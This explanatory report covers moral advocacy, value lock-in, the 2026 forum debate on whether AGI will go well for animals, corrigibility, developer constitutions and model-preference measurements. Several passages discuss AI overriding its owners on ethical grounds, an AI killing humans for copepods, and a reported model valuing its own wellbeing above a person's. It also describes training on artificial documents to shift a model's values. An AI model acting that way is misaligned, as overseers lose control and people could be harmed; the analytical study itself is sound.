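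*E* could also be negative. Tomasik has mixed feelings about preventing extinction, because he thinks colonising space might cause astronomical amounts of suffering. If *E* is −0.0001, then *U*/*N* + *E* is −0.00009. Bob would then do harm by his own standards if he helped humanity survive, though he would still do good by winning converts.

Jacy Reese Anthis (2018) makes a related case for advocacy in *Why I Prioritize Moral Circle Expansion Over Reducing Extinction Risk*. He wants people to give moral weight to beings they now neglect, such as farm animals and strange digital minds. He estimates that the expected value of the far future is close to zero, because powerful beings may go on using weaker ones for labour, experiments or entertainment. On that estimate, preventing extinction achieves little on average, while better values could turn one of the worst futures into one of the best.

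The careers advice charity 80,000 Hours argued that even someone unsure whether the future will be good should want humanity to survive, since later generations can study the question and decide. Anthis answers that survival also keeps bad options open, and that leaving the decision to later generations is only a good idea if they are likely to decide well, which a pessimist doubts. This seems right, but the case for survival only requires later generations to be somewhat better at correcting mistakes than at making new ones.

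Anthis concedes that technical research on making AI do what its designers intend is probably easier than changing society, which he calls the strongest argument against his position. He also thinks his cause is badly neglected. In 2018 he knew of only one organisation within effective altruism explicitly devoted to it, the Sentience Institute, which he had co-founded.

### If everyone did the same

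Tomasik points out that his argument also works for other values. Someone who loves number theory could campaign for a future full of proofs, and someone who wants to win souls for Christ could campaign for vast numbers of tiny minds that accept him as their saviour. He also uses cheesecake as an example. The argument therefore gives all these people a reason to stop working on survival and start recruiting one another's supporters.

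Suppose two groups expect to share a future worth 100 equally. Each can spend its money on increasing the total by 20, or on recruiting people to its values, which wins it 15 of the other group's share. If both increase the total, each gets 70. If only one recruits, it gets 75 and the other gets 45. If both recruit, each gets 50, which is 20 less than if neither had. Yet whatever the other group does, a group gets 5 more by recruiting. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and they use "defection" for the choice that gains at the other side's expense.

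In *Against moral advocacy* (2013), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano concludes that changing society's long-term values is probably not a reasonable goal for altruists. He considers success far-fetched, but his main objection is that it would not be particularly desirable.

The forum post *Considerations for growing the pie* quotes several of Christiano's reasons for increasing the total instead of one's share. He asks what you would do in a prisoner's dilemma against a perfect copy of yourself, made a moment ago. The copy will presumably choose whatever you choose, so you should cooperate. He then asks how different the copy would have to become before you defected. Thinking about such cases has persuaded him to cooperate often, even when he has no realistic hope that the other side will reciprocate.

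Tomasik considered this worry in his essay and thought that his own choice would have little effect on people with other values. Even if nine of them followed his example, the loss of survival work would be only ten times his own. In the example above, that is a loss of 0.00004 against a gain of 0.0002. But this comparison leaves out that the nine others would be recruiting too, perhaps from the same people, and his gain might disappear.

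Christiano also gives the practical reason that altruists depend on other people's help and approval, which are easier to get for a project that most people think is good. And he is inclined to give some weight to what others would want on reflection, even where he would want something else. Anyone who shares this inclination should give other people's futures a higher *E*, and even a modest increase would make recruiting a poor use of money.

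He has separately guessed that persuading another 10% of the world to share his values would raise the value of the future by less than 1%, counting only the effect on distant generations' values. Dividing the benefit of advocacy by ten to allow for this reduces it from 0.0002 to 0.00002 in the example, which is still five times the value of work on survival. The argument from cooperation therefore weakens Tomasik's conclusion more than doubts about how long values last do.

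A commenter under *Considerations for growing the pie* says that, in his experience, the people who do best in life try to get as much of the pie as they can while telling everyone else to help it grow. He would like more safeguards such as free-software licences, which stop a project's leader from taking over everyone's work at the end. The post itself accepts that people should defend their share and may need to answer defection with defection.

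### Tomasik changes his mind

Tomasik did not withdraw the model, but he later added a note to the top of his essay saying that he now disagrees with it insofar as it encourages defection in prisoner's dilemmas with many players. He had at first resisted Christiano's arguments, but came to think that compromise has more strategic value than he had realised.

The note distinguishes between two ways of spreading values. Everyone should welcome the first, which uses arguments and thought experiments to help people discover what they really care about. The second, promoting your own values for their own sake, wastes resources that could have gone to projects that benefit both sides.

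The same leaflet can do both, though. A description of how a hatchling dies may show a reader what she already cares about while leaving out the ten fish that live contentedly for 300 days. One test is whether the campaigner would be just as willing to hand out the best reply to the leaflet.

Tobias Baumann, in *Arguments for and against moral advocacy*, separates the effects of advocacy in much the same way, and thinks only the purely promotional part is uncooperative. But he also says people often keep the values they encounter first, or those held by people they respect. If so, a campaigner who reaches her listeners early may be choosing the values they will later "discover".

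Baumann doubts that advocacy is usually a contest in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Altruistic values are almost never exact opposites, and nobody wants to minimise total welfare. Expanding people's concern for others does little harm even to those who disagree with it. Anthis similarly says that when he raises the subject, nobody ever tells him, "But I like to keep my moral circle small!" He thinks that most people hold their indifference to animals casually and don't mind losing it.

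This is reassuring about spreading kindness to pigs, but less so about spreading a view in population axiology. The total view favoured starting the 120 lives, and the critical-level view opposed it. If the only question is whether those lives should begin, winning converts to one view works against the other, even though neither side wants to minimise welfare. Many people would also object if concern for insects meant giving up farming.

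### Moral trade

Rival campaigners can sometimes do better by making a deal. The philosopher Toby Ord calls an exchange between people with different moral views "moral trade" if each of them thinks it makes the world better.

Suppose a woman cares most about farm animals, and her brother cares most about poverty. She gives £500 a year to an animal campaign, which spares 20 chickens. He eats 25 chickens a year and wouldn't much mind stopping. If he stops and she gives the £500 to a malaria charity instead, five more chickens are spared and the charity gains £500 a year, without either of them changing the other's mind.

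Such deals depend on trust. The brother might have been about to give up chicken anyway, or might have started eating more of it to have something to sell. A superintelligence could help by checking whether people keep their promises, and perhaps by holding both sides to a bargain that lasts for centuries.

Trade could also work on a much larger scale. Supporters of utilitronium care about quantity, so they want distant galaxies, while most people care far more about what happens near home. If the supporters are 1% of the population, they might give up all claims nearby in return for 90% of the distant galaxies. Doubling their number to 2% could raise their share of those galaxies by no more than 10 percentage points, whereas in Tomasik's model it would double their expected gain. Good trading therefore weakens the case for recruiting, at least for views that already have some supporters.

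Fish can't trade, so someone has to bargain for them. The first few sympathisers may therefore matter far more than later ones. Baumann reaches a similar conclusion without relying on trade. Most societies care little about farm animals, but they still require stunning before slaughter and have basic welfare laws, which he thinks prevent a large part of the suffering that would otherwise occur. A little concern might also prevent much suffering in future. But people who love their dogs often do nothing for pigs, so that concern would have to extend to every being that can suffer.

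How much a minority can get also depends on how much everyone else would lose by granting its wishes. If the majority made its living from digital minds that suffered as they worked, sympathisers who made up 1% of the population probably couldn't afford to buy those minds' freedom, so it would matter a great deal whether sympathisers were 1% or 60%.

### Whether converts stay converted

Campaigns can provoke opposition that cancels them out. Baumann gives the example of the Westboro Baptist Church, whose campaign against gay people may have created more activists for gay rights. Technology may drive moral change. Perhaps slavery ended because industry made slaves less useful, and abolitionists had little to do with it.

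Baumann takes these objections seriously but doesn't find them decisive. Values can also influence technology, as when concern for animals speeds up work on meat grown without slaughter. A campaign's effect may even grow over time if its converts become campaigners. It could also help without changing anyone's values in the distant future, by producing more altruists who can act at important moments, such as by influencing how people build advanced AI.

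This still assumes that people with better values act better. Baumann notes that many supporters of animal rights want to preserve wilderness, which may be a counterexample. If most lives in the pond are as bad as Tomasik thinks, a campaign that taught people to love fish could lead them to create more ponds, and so more bad lives.

People who spread their values also risk spreading the wrong ones. One donor gave his entire 2014 donations budget to an animal charity when he thought spreading values mattered most, but he later changed his mind. He believed he had thought about his values more carefully than 99.9% of people, but that left about seven million who had thought just as carefully, and many of them disagreed with him. He came to prefer work on survival, partly because people with very different values can agree on it and partly because it gives everyone more time to find out who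 is right.

His argument is strongest against conclusions such as filling the universe with tiny happy beings, which he was unsure about. It is weaker against campaigns that ask people to look at evidence they have avoided. Survival gives people time to think only if the values that shape the future can still change.

### Persuading the builders or the public

One forum commenter on Anthis's essay argued that concern for animals would rarely make the difference between a good and a terrible future with AI. Designers with narrow sympathies might still build a system that learned better values than their own, while those with wide sympathies might make some other moral mistake or a technical one. If the designers' attitude to animals proved crucial, the commenter thought, opening a petting zoo at the AI company DeepMind would be a better plan than abolishing factory farming.

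Tomasik's model gives everyone an equal chance of deciding the future. But if a few hundred researchers will decide it, nearly everyone converted by an ordinary campaign will have no say. Baumann suggests influencing the values of the people who shape technology. However, lobbying them directly could annoy them, and it may be hard to move their values far from those of their friends and families.

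How much the builders matter depends on what they tell the system to do. Writers on advocacy mostly compare advocacy with work on survival or safety and do not work through the different instructions the system could be given, so the comparison here is this report's own analysis. For example, a campaign to make the pain of wild fish count might be able to persuade either a million of the world's eight billion people or three of the twelve people who decide what a superintelligence will be told.

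With a fixed goal, only the builders' views matter, so the million members of the public make no difference unless they influence the builders, for example by voting for politicians who regulate them. If four of the twelve builders already agree and a majority decides, persuading three more is enough to include fish in the goal. But a rival campaign that won back one of the seven would leave the builders tied. Whichever campaign won, persuading a few builders would have determined how the system treated every fish on Earth.

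If the system follows people's present preferences, how much the number of supporters matters depends on the rule for combining those preferences. If every person directs an equal share of resources, winning a million converts gives supporters control of another 0.0125% of resources. If the majority decides everything, those converts change nothing unless they bring the number of supporters past four billion. Tomasik's formula fits the first rule but not the second. The three builders count as only three people out of eight billion under either rule, but they have more influence when they choose the rule.

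If a system that follows present preferences is free to influence people, it also has a reason to undo the campaign's work, because people who don't care about fish are easier to satisfy.

Extrapolated values are harder to influence. CEV would already take into account any argument in the campaign's leaflets that holds up on reflection, and discard the rest. Converting a million people matters only if their current views affect what they would value after reflection. Suppose that 80% of those who care about fish now would still care after reflection, and that 80% of those who don't care now would come to care. Then 800,000 of the million would care after reflection whether or not the campaign had reached them. If the figures are 90% and 30%, the campaign raises that number from 300,000 to 900,000.

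Anthis mentions coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as a possible case in which advocacy would have no effect, although he thinks people's current moral views would probably matter even then. According to *Considerations for growing the pie*, the long-term future may matter more in worlds where people would converge on reflection. In such a world, many people would come to share your values anyway, so making sure the reflection happens is more useful than recruiting.

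A campaign could also work by changing what kind of people others wish to be, since CEV takes that into account. Somebody who learns to admire gentleness may end up caring about fish without having read about them. A manipulative campaign could backfire, because people who would resent how they acquired a wish might not want the machine to count it. The most effective target may still be the starting group. If the three converted builders persuaded the others to extrapolate the wishes of animals as well as people, they might do more for fish than the million.

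If the builders instruct the system to find out what is morally right and do it, persuading people that the pain of fish matters achieves nothing. If that pain does matter, the system should discover this by itself, and if it doesn't, the campaign was mistaken. Advocacy can only affect whether the builders give that instruction, with two possible exceptions. If the system treats people's moral intuitions as evidence, a campaign that changes those intuitions also changes the evidence. And if the builders add a compromise between human values in case there are no moral truths, the number of people who support a view may matter again.

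### When values can no longer change

Value lock-in is a state in which the values that steer the future can no longer be changed. Tomasik thinks the values people campaign for today will very probably disappear over time. But he sees some chance that within a few centuries a single power will control the future and preserve its goals indefinitely. Even without such a power, distant regions of space might each keep their own values if nobody could conquer them.

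Anthis describes other ways it could happen. The designers of an AI could fix its values, or at least make them independent of what anyone else thinks. Humanity could send out colony ships too fast for later moral progress to catch up with them. Or society could become so spread out and varied that no movement could change it.

A campaign's lasting effect depends heavily on when lock-in comes. Suppose half of the remaining converts drift away every 20 years. Of a million converts, about 707,000 remain after ten years and about 31,000 after a hundred. The campaign could therefore have a permanent effect if lock-in comes in ten years, but almost all of its effect will have gone if lock-in takes a hundred, unless the converts recruit others.

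Lock-in also changes who needs persuading:

| Instruction | If values lock in when the system starts | If people can still change the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed goal | Only the builders' views at that moment matter | Voters, governments and later builders matter too |
| Present preferences | A campaign has to peak on the day the system records them | Campaigns never end, and the system may join in |
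| Extrapolated values | The starting group and the method are permanent | People left out can campaign to be added |
| Find out what is right | Choosing this instruction is the last choice people make | People who dislike the answer can campaign to withdraw it |

If the system has a fixed goal, the values of people other than its builders are irrelevant only if nobody can revise that goal. If it is instructed to find the moral truth, persuading people about fish is useless only if they cannot withdraw the instruction when they hear the answer. If it follows coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the date on which it takes people's views matters less only if reflection would lead people to the same conclusions whatever their starting views.

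Lock-in also makes cooperation harder. Baumann points out that rival campaigners meet repeatedly, which gives each side a reason to behave well now so that the other will behave well later. That reason disappears if they expect the system to lock in everyone's values next year. They could still make a binding deal in advance, and Tomasik's essay recommends building institutions for compromise, but they would have to agree while each side still thought it might lose.

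People could also try to prevent any set of values from being locked in. *Don’t leave your fingerprints on the future* argues that most people would do worse by their own standards if they locked in their present morals, and that they would rather leave room for moral growth. Rivals might support preventing lock-in more readily than each other's values, since each can hope to win the argument eventually.

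Some outcomes are permanent even if values stay open to change, since people who change their minds can't bring back an extinct species. Someone who expects later generations to be crueller than today's might prefer to lock in a tolerable compromise now, even though this would stop kinder people from improving it.

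## The 2026 debate on animals and what language models are told

Animals have no part in choosing what an AI is told to do, so how they fare would depend on the people who choose. From 23 to 29 March 2026, the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for that movement, hosted a debate on the claim "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll go well for animals." Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or surpasses people at virtually all intellectual tasks. Many participants assumed that AI would keep advancing beyond that level.

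### How the vote worked

Anyone who logged in could vote by placing a marker on a slider between full disagreement and full agreement. In *Announcing* (2026), Toby Tremlett, who ran the debate week, first worded the claim as "it'll probably go well for animals" and defined "probably" as 70%. A reader objected that this made little sense on a slider, because someone who put the chance at 60% should simply vote no. Tremlett planned to drop "probably", and the final claim in EA Forum's *AGI & Animals Debate Week* (2026) omits it.

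In the week's discussion thread, *AGI & Animals*, Tremlett (2026) let voters decide what "goes well" meant. Steven Rouk commented there that he saw a slight majority on the disagreeing side of the final chart. One cluster of voters mostly disagreed, another slightly agreed, and hardly anyone mostly agreed.

People chose whether to vote, so the result doesn't show what the public, AI researchers or even most users of the forum think. Voters could also mean different things by the same position on the slider. Michael Dickens thought the chance was about 70% and wondered whether he should vote in the exact middle. Jim Buhler voted 0% without believing that things would go badly for animals.

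### Why one estimate is 30% and another 70%

Simon Eckerström Liedholm, a biologist who works on strategy at Wild Animal Initiative, put the chance at about 30%. He counts things as going well for humans if they are at least as well off as now. For animals, the ratio of their positive to negative experiences must be above 1 and meaningfully higher than today.

These definitions already contain a view about which futures are good. Suppose animals now have 100 units of positive experience and 200 of negative, and a later world has 1,200 and 1,000. The ratio has risen from 0.5 to 1.2, so this counts as things going well, although there is five times as much suffering. Someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering would disagree. A world without animals has no ratio, so the definition doesn't determine whether emptying the pond would be an improvement.

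Liedholm expects that an AI that serves people well will probably have values close to the average person's today, which permit factory farming. People express concern for animals in surveys but mostly don't act on it, and they tend to ignore suffering in the wild. If AGI arrives in five to 25 years, there may be too little time for these attitudes to change, and if values then lock in, they never will. He started from an uninformed 50% chance that AGI would go well for animals and lowered it for these reasons. He sees two main ways it could still go well. People's values could keep developing, or animals could benefit by accident, for example if meat grown from cells becomes cheaper than farmed meat.

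Dickens (2026), in *I used to think aligned ASI would be good*, reached a much higher figure by asking how people would come to control a superintelligence. An AI is "aligned" if it pursues the goals it was meant to have. Dickens gives a 15% chance that today's methods of alignment, or extensions of them, work. He gives another 30% to futures in which people have time to find a deeper solution, because progress is slow or because they decide to pause. A deeper solution might resemble coherent extrapolated volition, and he thinks it would have an 80% chance of being good for animals. For today's methods, he sees no strong reason to move that chance from 50%. If people succeed at alignment, the overall chance of a good outcome for animals is therefore (30% × 80% + 15% × 50%) ÷ 45% = 70%.

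Dickens expects today's methods to fail and thinks that such a failure would probably kill everyone. So the futures he expects to go well for humans are mainly those in which somebody found a deeper solution. This explains most of the gap between the two estimates, and how kind people are explains little of it. Replacing Dickens's 50% for today's methods with Liedholm's 30% only lowers the total to about 63%.

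Liedholm identifies the same issue. He says he would change his estimate given clear evidence that AGI could go well for humans only through something like indirect normativity, and not by obeying people's present preferences. They therefore disagree largely about which way of handing over the decision can work for people.

Dickens's weights are guesses, and he doesn't always use the same ones. In another post from the same week, he gives all of today's research programmes together less than a 5% chance of solving alignment. With 5% in place of 15%, his total rises to about 76%. Oddly, the outlook for animals improves as his trust in current research falls, but only because more of the bad futures drop out of the calculation.

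Aidan Kankyoku also estimated 70%, and didn't find it reassuring. He asked whether animal advocates could trust that the usual efforts to make AI safe for people would protect animals too. According to *Best of* (2026), a selection of posts from the week, he argued that even a 10% chance of a bad outcome for animals would be worth working to reduce, and that animal welfare and AI alignment are part of one wider effort to make AI go well.

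### How benefits for people might reach animals

Several voters pointed out that technology has so far been good for people and bad for farm animals. Erich Grunewald replied that its effect on animals could reverse. He argued that farmed meat may have little room left to become tastier or cheaper, while the alternatives have a lot, so people should eventually have to give up less to be kind to animals.

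The debate also included a live discussion, which Tremlett (2026), in *AGI & Animals Symposium (Thursday 5-7pm UK)*, hosted in the comments. There Hannah McKay, who studies animal welfare at the research group Rethink Priorities, separated five ways in which a good future for people might also become a good one for animals:

1. People who feel secure and prosperous may extend their concern to more beings. But rich societies built factory farms while their citizens were reporting more concern for animals.
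2. Richer people may spend more on animal welfare, if the wealth reaches those who would spend it that way.
3. AI may remove the obstacles to replacing farmed meat. It may also make conventional farming more efficient, and regulation could hold up the alternatives.
4. Better institutions may take animals into account, though perhaps only if someone writes animals into their objectives.
5. The AI may reason its way to giving animals' suffering great weight, and act on this without being asked.

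Only the fifth would have a machine decide how much animals' lives matter. McKay thinks this is possible, but worries that an AI will instead closely follow people's present values. The third could end factory farming without anyone, human or machine, forming a view about whether a chicken's life is worth living. Lee Wall, another participant, thought there was a more than 85% chance that factory farms would be gone a century after AGI, because the best way to make delicious food probably doesn't involve a suffering animal.

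Cheap meat wouldn't help wild animals, which far outnumber farmed ones. Alistair Stewart of the Center for Reducing Suffering suggested that people wouldn't need an unusual moral theory to want to help wild animals. Most people feel sad when they watch hyenas eat a baby gazelle alive, and they could simply order a powerful enough AI to prevent such deaths while keeping nature beautiful and complex. But the AI would still have to decide what the hyenas should eat and how many gazelles there should be, neither of which follows from feeling sad about the gazelle.

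A participant called Jo_ doubted that good intentions matter much, arguing that people have affected total animal welfare mostly through changes in land use, whatever they felt about animals. A society that loved wildlife might fill its land with animals living bad lives, while an indifferent one might leave few wild animals. Whether the second would be better for animals depends on whether most wild lives are worth living.

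Peter Wildeford, who voted near the middle, distinguished two readings of the claim. On one reading, whatever makes AI good for people also makes it good for animals. He is pessimistic about this, since an AI that learned its values by imitating people around 2025 would not automatically arrive at better ones. On the other reading, we assume only that things somehow went well for people, and ask what else is probably true of that world. It is probably rich and technologically advanced, which makes factory farming less likely to survive. Someone could therefore agree with the claim on the second reading and still think that making AI safe for people does nothing for animals.

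### Probably good, but bad on average

A change can be likely to do good and still have a negative expected value. Jo_ thought that AI would improve matters for animals in most scenarios, whether or not people controlled it, but saw a small chance that it would spread wild animals to other planets. Jo_ put this chance at perhaps 0.1% for an AI that had escaped human control, and at least ten times as high for one that served people, who may want wildlife around them.

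Suppose the chance is 1% and spreading wildlife would be 1,000 times as bad as the other outcomes are good. The expected value is then 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000, or about −9, even though 99 futures in 100 are good. Tremlett replied that an AI capable of transforming planets would also be among the hardest to control, so these planets might exist mostly in futures where people had lost control. Jo_ accepted that this could undermine the tenfold difference.

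In *Cost-effectiveness model for AI alignment-to-animals vs. alignment-in-general*, Dickens (2026) compares a dollar spent on making an aligned AI care about animals with a dollar spent on alignment itself. The first dollar matters only if somebody solves alignment and the aligned AI would otherwise have been bad for animals. Dickens gives the first condition a 12% chance and the second 30%, so the chance that both are true is 3.6%.

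On the other side, he guesses that the animal problem is between 3 and 30 times cheaper to solve. He also multiplies the value of early work by between 1 and 10, because it draws others into a field that barely exists. If these ranges average about 12 and 4, a dollar for animals buys about 1.7 times as much progress (12 × 4 × 0.036), the figure his model gives. Counting only the benefit to animals, the ratio is 2.7, with a 90% range from 0.34 to 7.9. If early work draws in nobody else, general alignment work is instead 1.5 times better for animals.

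Dickens is even less certain about another input, how bad the bad future would be. He assumes it is between 1% and 10% as bad as the good future is good, because he expects the good one to be designed for flourishing. But he allows that someone could reasonably assume it is 100 times as bad, if it were full of suffering wild animals.

This can also change whether solving alignment is good for animals on average. If the good future is worth 1 and the bad one is worth −*B*, solving alignment is worth 0.7 − 0.3*B* to them on average, because Dickens's model counts an AI that escapes control as neither good nor bad for animals. This value is negative whenever *B* is above about 2.3, and at a *B* of 100 it is −29.3. A donor who gave suffering that much weight would conclude that general alignment work harms animals on average, while agreeing with Dickens that it has a 70% chance of helping them.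 The donor could not choose *B* just by forecasting what AI will do, because *B* also depends on how much happiness makes up for a given amount of suffering.

### Relying on no answer

Jim Buhler thinks these estimates are worth very little. He argues that many considerations could reverse the conclusion, and that we have surely overlooked some of them. Even with a complete list, we would have to weigh conflicting evidence using judgements we can't explain, and he sees little reason to expect those judgements to do better than chance. His vote of 0% meant that nobody should believe AI will go well for animals. He doesn't think we should believe the opposite either, and he wants people to choose their projects without assuming any answer.

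He also objected to crediting AI safety with the end of factory farming, because animal farming would probably also end if people lost control of an AI and it killed or disempowered them. Keeping people in charge preserves the farms at least for a while, so replacing the farms later only removes a harm that human survival had prolonged. This is a fair point about farm animals, but it compares a future with people to one in which they may all be dead, and most people would be very hard to persuade that the second is a benefit.

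A donor can follow Buhler's caution more easily than an optimiser can. A donor who doubts every forecast about the distant future can fund something else. A system that maximises expected value has to assign a number to each outcome, and if its designers don't supply one, it will use whatever number it arrives at. To make it behave as Buhler recommends, somebody would have to choose which effects to leave out of its decisions and design it to ignore them.

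### Giving an AI values or keeping it correctable

If people's present values are bad for animals, one response is to give the AI better ones. Another is to make it "corrigible", meaning it does what the people in charge ask and lets them change its goals. Dickens thinks an aligned superintelligence must either be corrigible or have values that nobody can change any longer, although he hopes someone will find a third possibility.

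In the symposium, Stewart leaned towards giving AI good values rather than making it purely obedient. He had the impression that concern for animals is much more common at Anthropic than in society as a whole. If Anthropic built AGI first and gave it that concern, animals might do better than under a purely obedient system, which most people would use without thinking of animals. Tremlett preferred a corrigible system, perhaps with some limits on what it would do. He thought our present values were likely to be wrong and wanted more time to improve them.

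Stewart answered that whoever controls an obedient AI could use it in ways that prevent anyone from ever giving it better values. Tremlett conceded that he had not thought enough about the concentration of power. If a handful of people give the orders, only they can correct the system, and everyone else, including the animals, depends on them changing their minds.

Dickens is also uneasy about the alternative. An AI that banned factory farming against its owners' wishes would be acting on its own view of ethics, and an AI willing to do that could cause a catastrophe if its goals were even slightly wrong. The same willingness that would help farm animals would let Metzinger's machine end human births. A system that overruled people only when they were mistaken would need some way to tell when they were, and people disagree about that.

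Even among advocates, it isn't obvious what the better values are. Anima International's *What would an animal-aligned AI be aligned to?* points out that people understand the phrase "aligning AI to animal welfare" differently. One person may want an AI that is "not speciesist", meaning it doesn't discount a being's interests because of its species. Another may want an AI that tries to end factory farming. The first kind of AI could still conclude that a hen on a good free-range farm has a life worth living, and that there should be more such hens.

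### How advocacy could backfire

Liedholm supports advocacy for animals within AI but lists several ways such advocacy could do harm. He worries most that people who care about animals will push for an ideal system instead of one that works. He guesses that an AI with idealised values would be much harder to build safely than an obedient one. If the attempt failed and the AI killed everybody, the advocates would have made things worse for people, and perhaps for animals too.

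A system could also take the concern too literally, as in Dearnaley's objection to giving insects a vote. Liedholm imagines an AI that treats the death of all humans as minor collateral damage in creating a better world for copepods, which are tiny sea crustaceans. He opposes giving any AI a strong utilitarian commitment to animals as a final goal.

Other risks are more immediate. A rule that a chatbot must never help plan a meal with meat would annoy its users, and companies train models partly on people's ratings of their answers. In *Which types of AI alignment research are most likely to be good for all sentient beings?* (2026), Dickens explains that if a model brings up animal suffering when someone asks for a recipe, users might mark it down, and the training would then remove the concern. He therefore ranks this kind of training as the worst for animals of the 12 kinds of alignment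 research he considers. He ranks theoretical work and research on cooperation between many agents highest, but admits that both are hard to make progress on.

He also notes that research that lets people see inside a model, or read an honest account of its reasoning, would awkwardly also help them notice if the model cared more about animals than its users did, and "fix" it. But he thinks that without such control, the model would probably kill everyone anyway.

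Jo_ would have been reluctant to give $500,000 to animal-specific alignment at this stage, suspecting that early work on AI safety may have done more harm than good. There is also a political risk that if animal advocates can persuade a company to adopt their values, the meat industry, which has far more money, can do the same for its own.

On the other hand, advocates who wait may miss their chance. Anima International's *Aligning AI to Animal Welfare* argues that once AIs take over training better AIs, each generation will reflect the character of the one before. The start of that process could be the last opportunity to influence animals' welfare far into the future. But advocates may have more allies than they expect. According to *Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you're AI-pilled?*, many people in AI safety have done significant work for animals and have more developed ideas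 than the animal movement about what superintelligence would mean for animals.

### What developers write down

Developers have already started to write instructions on such matters. In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which describes the character and values it wants them to have. It lists the welfare of animals and of all sentient beings among the many considerations Claude should weigh in deciding how to respond. This is unusual, since an earlier review cited by Eckerström Liedholm found that only two of about 70 AI guidelines and policy documents explicitly mentioned animal welfare.

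Anthropic gives no weights for the items on the list, which also includes people's autonomy, their privacy, the rule of law and much else. It doesn't specify, for example, how many hens' suffering would justify overriding a farmer's wishes. Dickens calls the document's stance on animals muddled and guesses that an AI trained on it would not ban factory farming against the preferences of the people it works for.

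Anthropic avoids choosing a moral theory. It asks Claude to treat ethical questions with the rigour and humility appropriate to open questions of fact, and to spread its confidence over several views. It says it uses "good" in the word's ordinary sense, whatever that turns out to be. This resembles an indirect instruction such as Bostrom's. The constitution does not define a life worth living or include a rule for adding lives together.

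But for now, Anthropic wants Claude to prioritise not undermining legitimate human oversight, even over its other ethical values. Claude should behave conventionally by default, and treat a conclusion that conflicts with very widely shared values as a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong. If Metzinger's argument convinced Claude, it could explain the argument to people but would have strong instructions not to act on it. On questions such as abortion, where informed people disagree because their values differ, Claude should present the arguments fairly and generally not volunteer its own opinion.

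Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, has defended using guidelines instead of fixed rules, according to Liedholm. A model that has to follow a rule even when the result is plainly bad may learn the wrong lesson. Guidelines avoid this, but they rely more on the model's judgement, which training has formed and nobody can fully inspect.

OpenAI's Model Spec, the corresponding document for its models, relies more on instructions. It gives priority to OpenAI's own rules, then to instructions from businesses that build on its models, and then to the user's. In the late 2025 versions, OpenAI told its models not to adopt additional goals of their own, and in particular not to enforce law or morality. When a topic has several sides, the models should by default describe the significant views fairly.

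This is closer to having a system follow people's present orders within fixed limits. If the owner of the pond asked such a model to help empty it, the owner's views about fish would matter more than the model's. Neither company has left it to a model to decide which lives should exist. Both documents mainly govern assistants that answer questions and carry out tasks for people. Dickens thinks it vanishingly unlikely that a constitution would shape the real preferences of a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods. He still favours mentioning animals in one, partly because this is easy and may get the company's staff to think about them.

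### What models choose when they have to trade lives

A model can have weights in practice even if the document it is given doesn't state any. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues tried to measure these weights. They gave models two outcomes at a time, required them to pick the one they preferred, and repeated the question with the order reversed. They then looked for the set of scores that best predicted all the choices.

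To compare lives, the researchers varied how many people an outcome saved and which country those people came from. For each country they fitted a curve on which the score rises with the logarithm of the number saved. If saving *N* people scores ln *N* + 2.3 for one country and ln *N* for another, then saving one person from the first country scores about the same as saving ten from the second, an exchange rate of ten to one. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, the paper reported a rate of roughly ten American lives to one Japanese life. It also reported that GPT-4o valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

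It seems unlikely that anyone at OpenAI chose such a rate. If the measurements are right, a model can acquire from its training a ranking of lives that its developers never wrote down, and a more powerful system might act on such a ranking.

But the method can turn a weak preference into a high rate. In the example, the score rises by 2.3 when the number saved goes from one to ten. If a model's score rose by only 0.23, a gap of 0.23 between the two countries would be enough to produce the same rate of ten to one. That model might have only a slight habit of picking one country's name and hardly distinguish between saving one person and saving ten.

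The forced choice adds to the problem, since a model that regards all lives as equal has no way to say so. In the interviews behind NICE's values for states of health, people name the point at which two options are equally good. Here the researchers have to infer that point from choices between options the model may always have seen as equal. The preferences models express in surveys can also shift with small changes in how the questions are presented, as Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025).

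A blogger who writes as Arctotherium repeated the exercise with later models in October 2025 and found large differences between them. xAI's Grok 4 Fast came closest to treating groups of people equally. Because the repeat used the same kind of forced choice, it can't show that the rates would govern what the models do elsewhere.

On a logarithmic curve, saving 20 people instead of ten adds as much to the score as saving 20 million instead of ten million. An optimiser that adopted this curve for each group would behave like the logarithmic version of Hong's proposal, protecting small groups even when this meant enormous losses for large ones. However, the choices in the experiment concern people who already exist, so a model's preference for saving ten strangers rather than five doesn't show whether it would favour ten more people being born.

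### Measuring and training concern for animals

Other tests assess what models write about animals. The Animal Harm Benchmark scores a model's answers on their risk of leading to animal harm, and CompassionBench compares models by the concern their answers show for the welfare of sentient beings.

In *Alignment Midtraining for Animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) used the first of these benchmarks to test whether training could change a model's attitude. They further trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta, on artificial documents that reflected concern for animals, and trained a second copy in the same way on documents about urban density. They then gave both copies the usual training to follow instructions. The copy trained on the animal documents scored 55.7% on the benchmark, and the other scored 44.8%.

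Any extra training might have changed the score, but the second copy was trained the same way on documents about a different subject, so the gap of about 11 points probably comes from the subject. The first copy also scored higher on a separate test of compassion towards people, and Brazilek and Tidmarsh report no significant change in its safety or general ability. Concern for animals didn't seem to reduce concern for people, at least in a model of this size.

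A higher score still depends on what the people who wrote the benchmark count as harm. If a user asks whether to cull deer that would otherwise starve, readers may disagree about whether it is kinder to shoot them or leave them alone. A model could also learn to write gently about animals without taking their welfare into account when it books a holiday or runs a farm.

Liedholm would rather advocates work with AI companies than flood the internet with artificial text about animals, which he compares to manipulating Google's search results. The experiment makes his worry more concrete, because if documents can make a model kinder to animals, other documents could probably make it more indifferent. The people who wrote them would not need to persuade voters.
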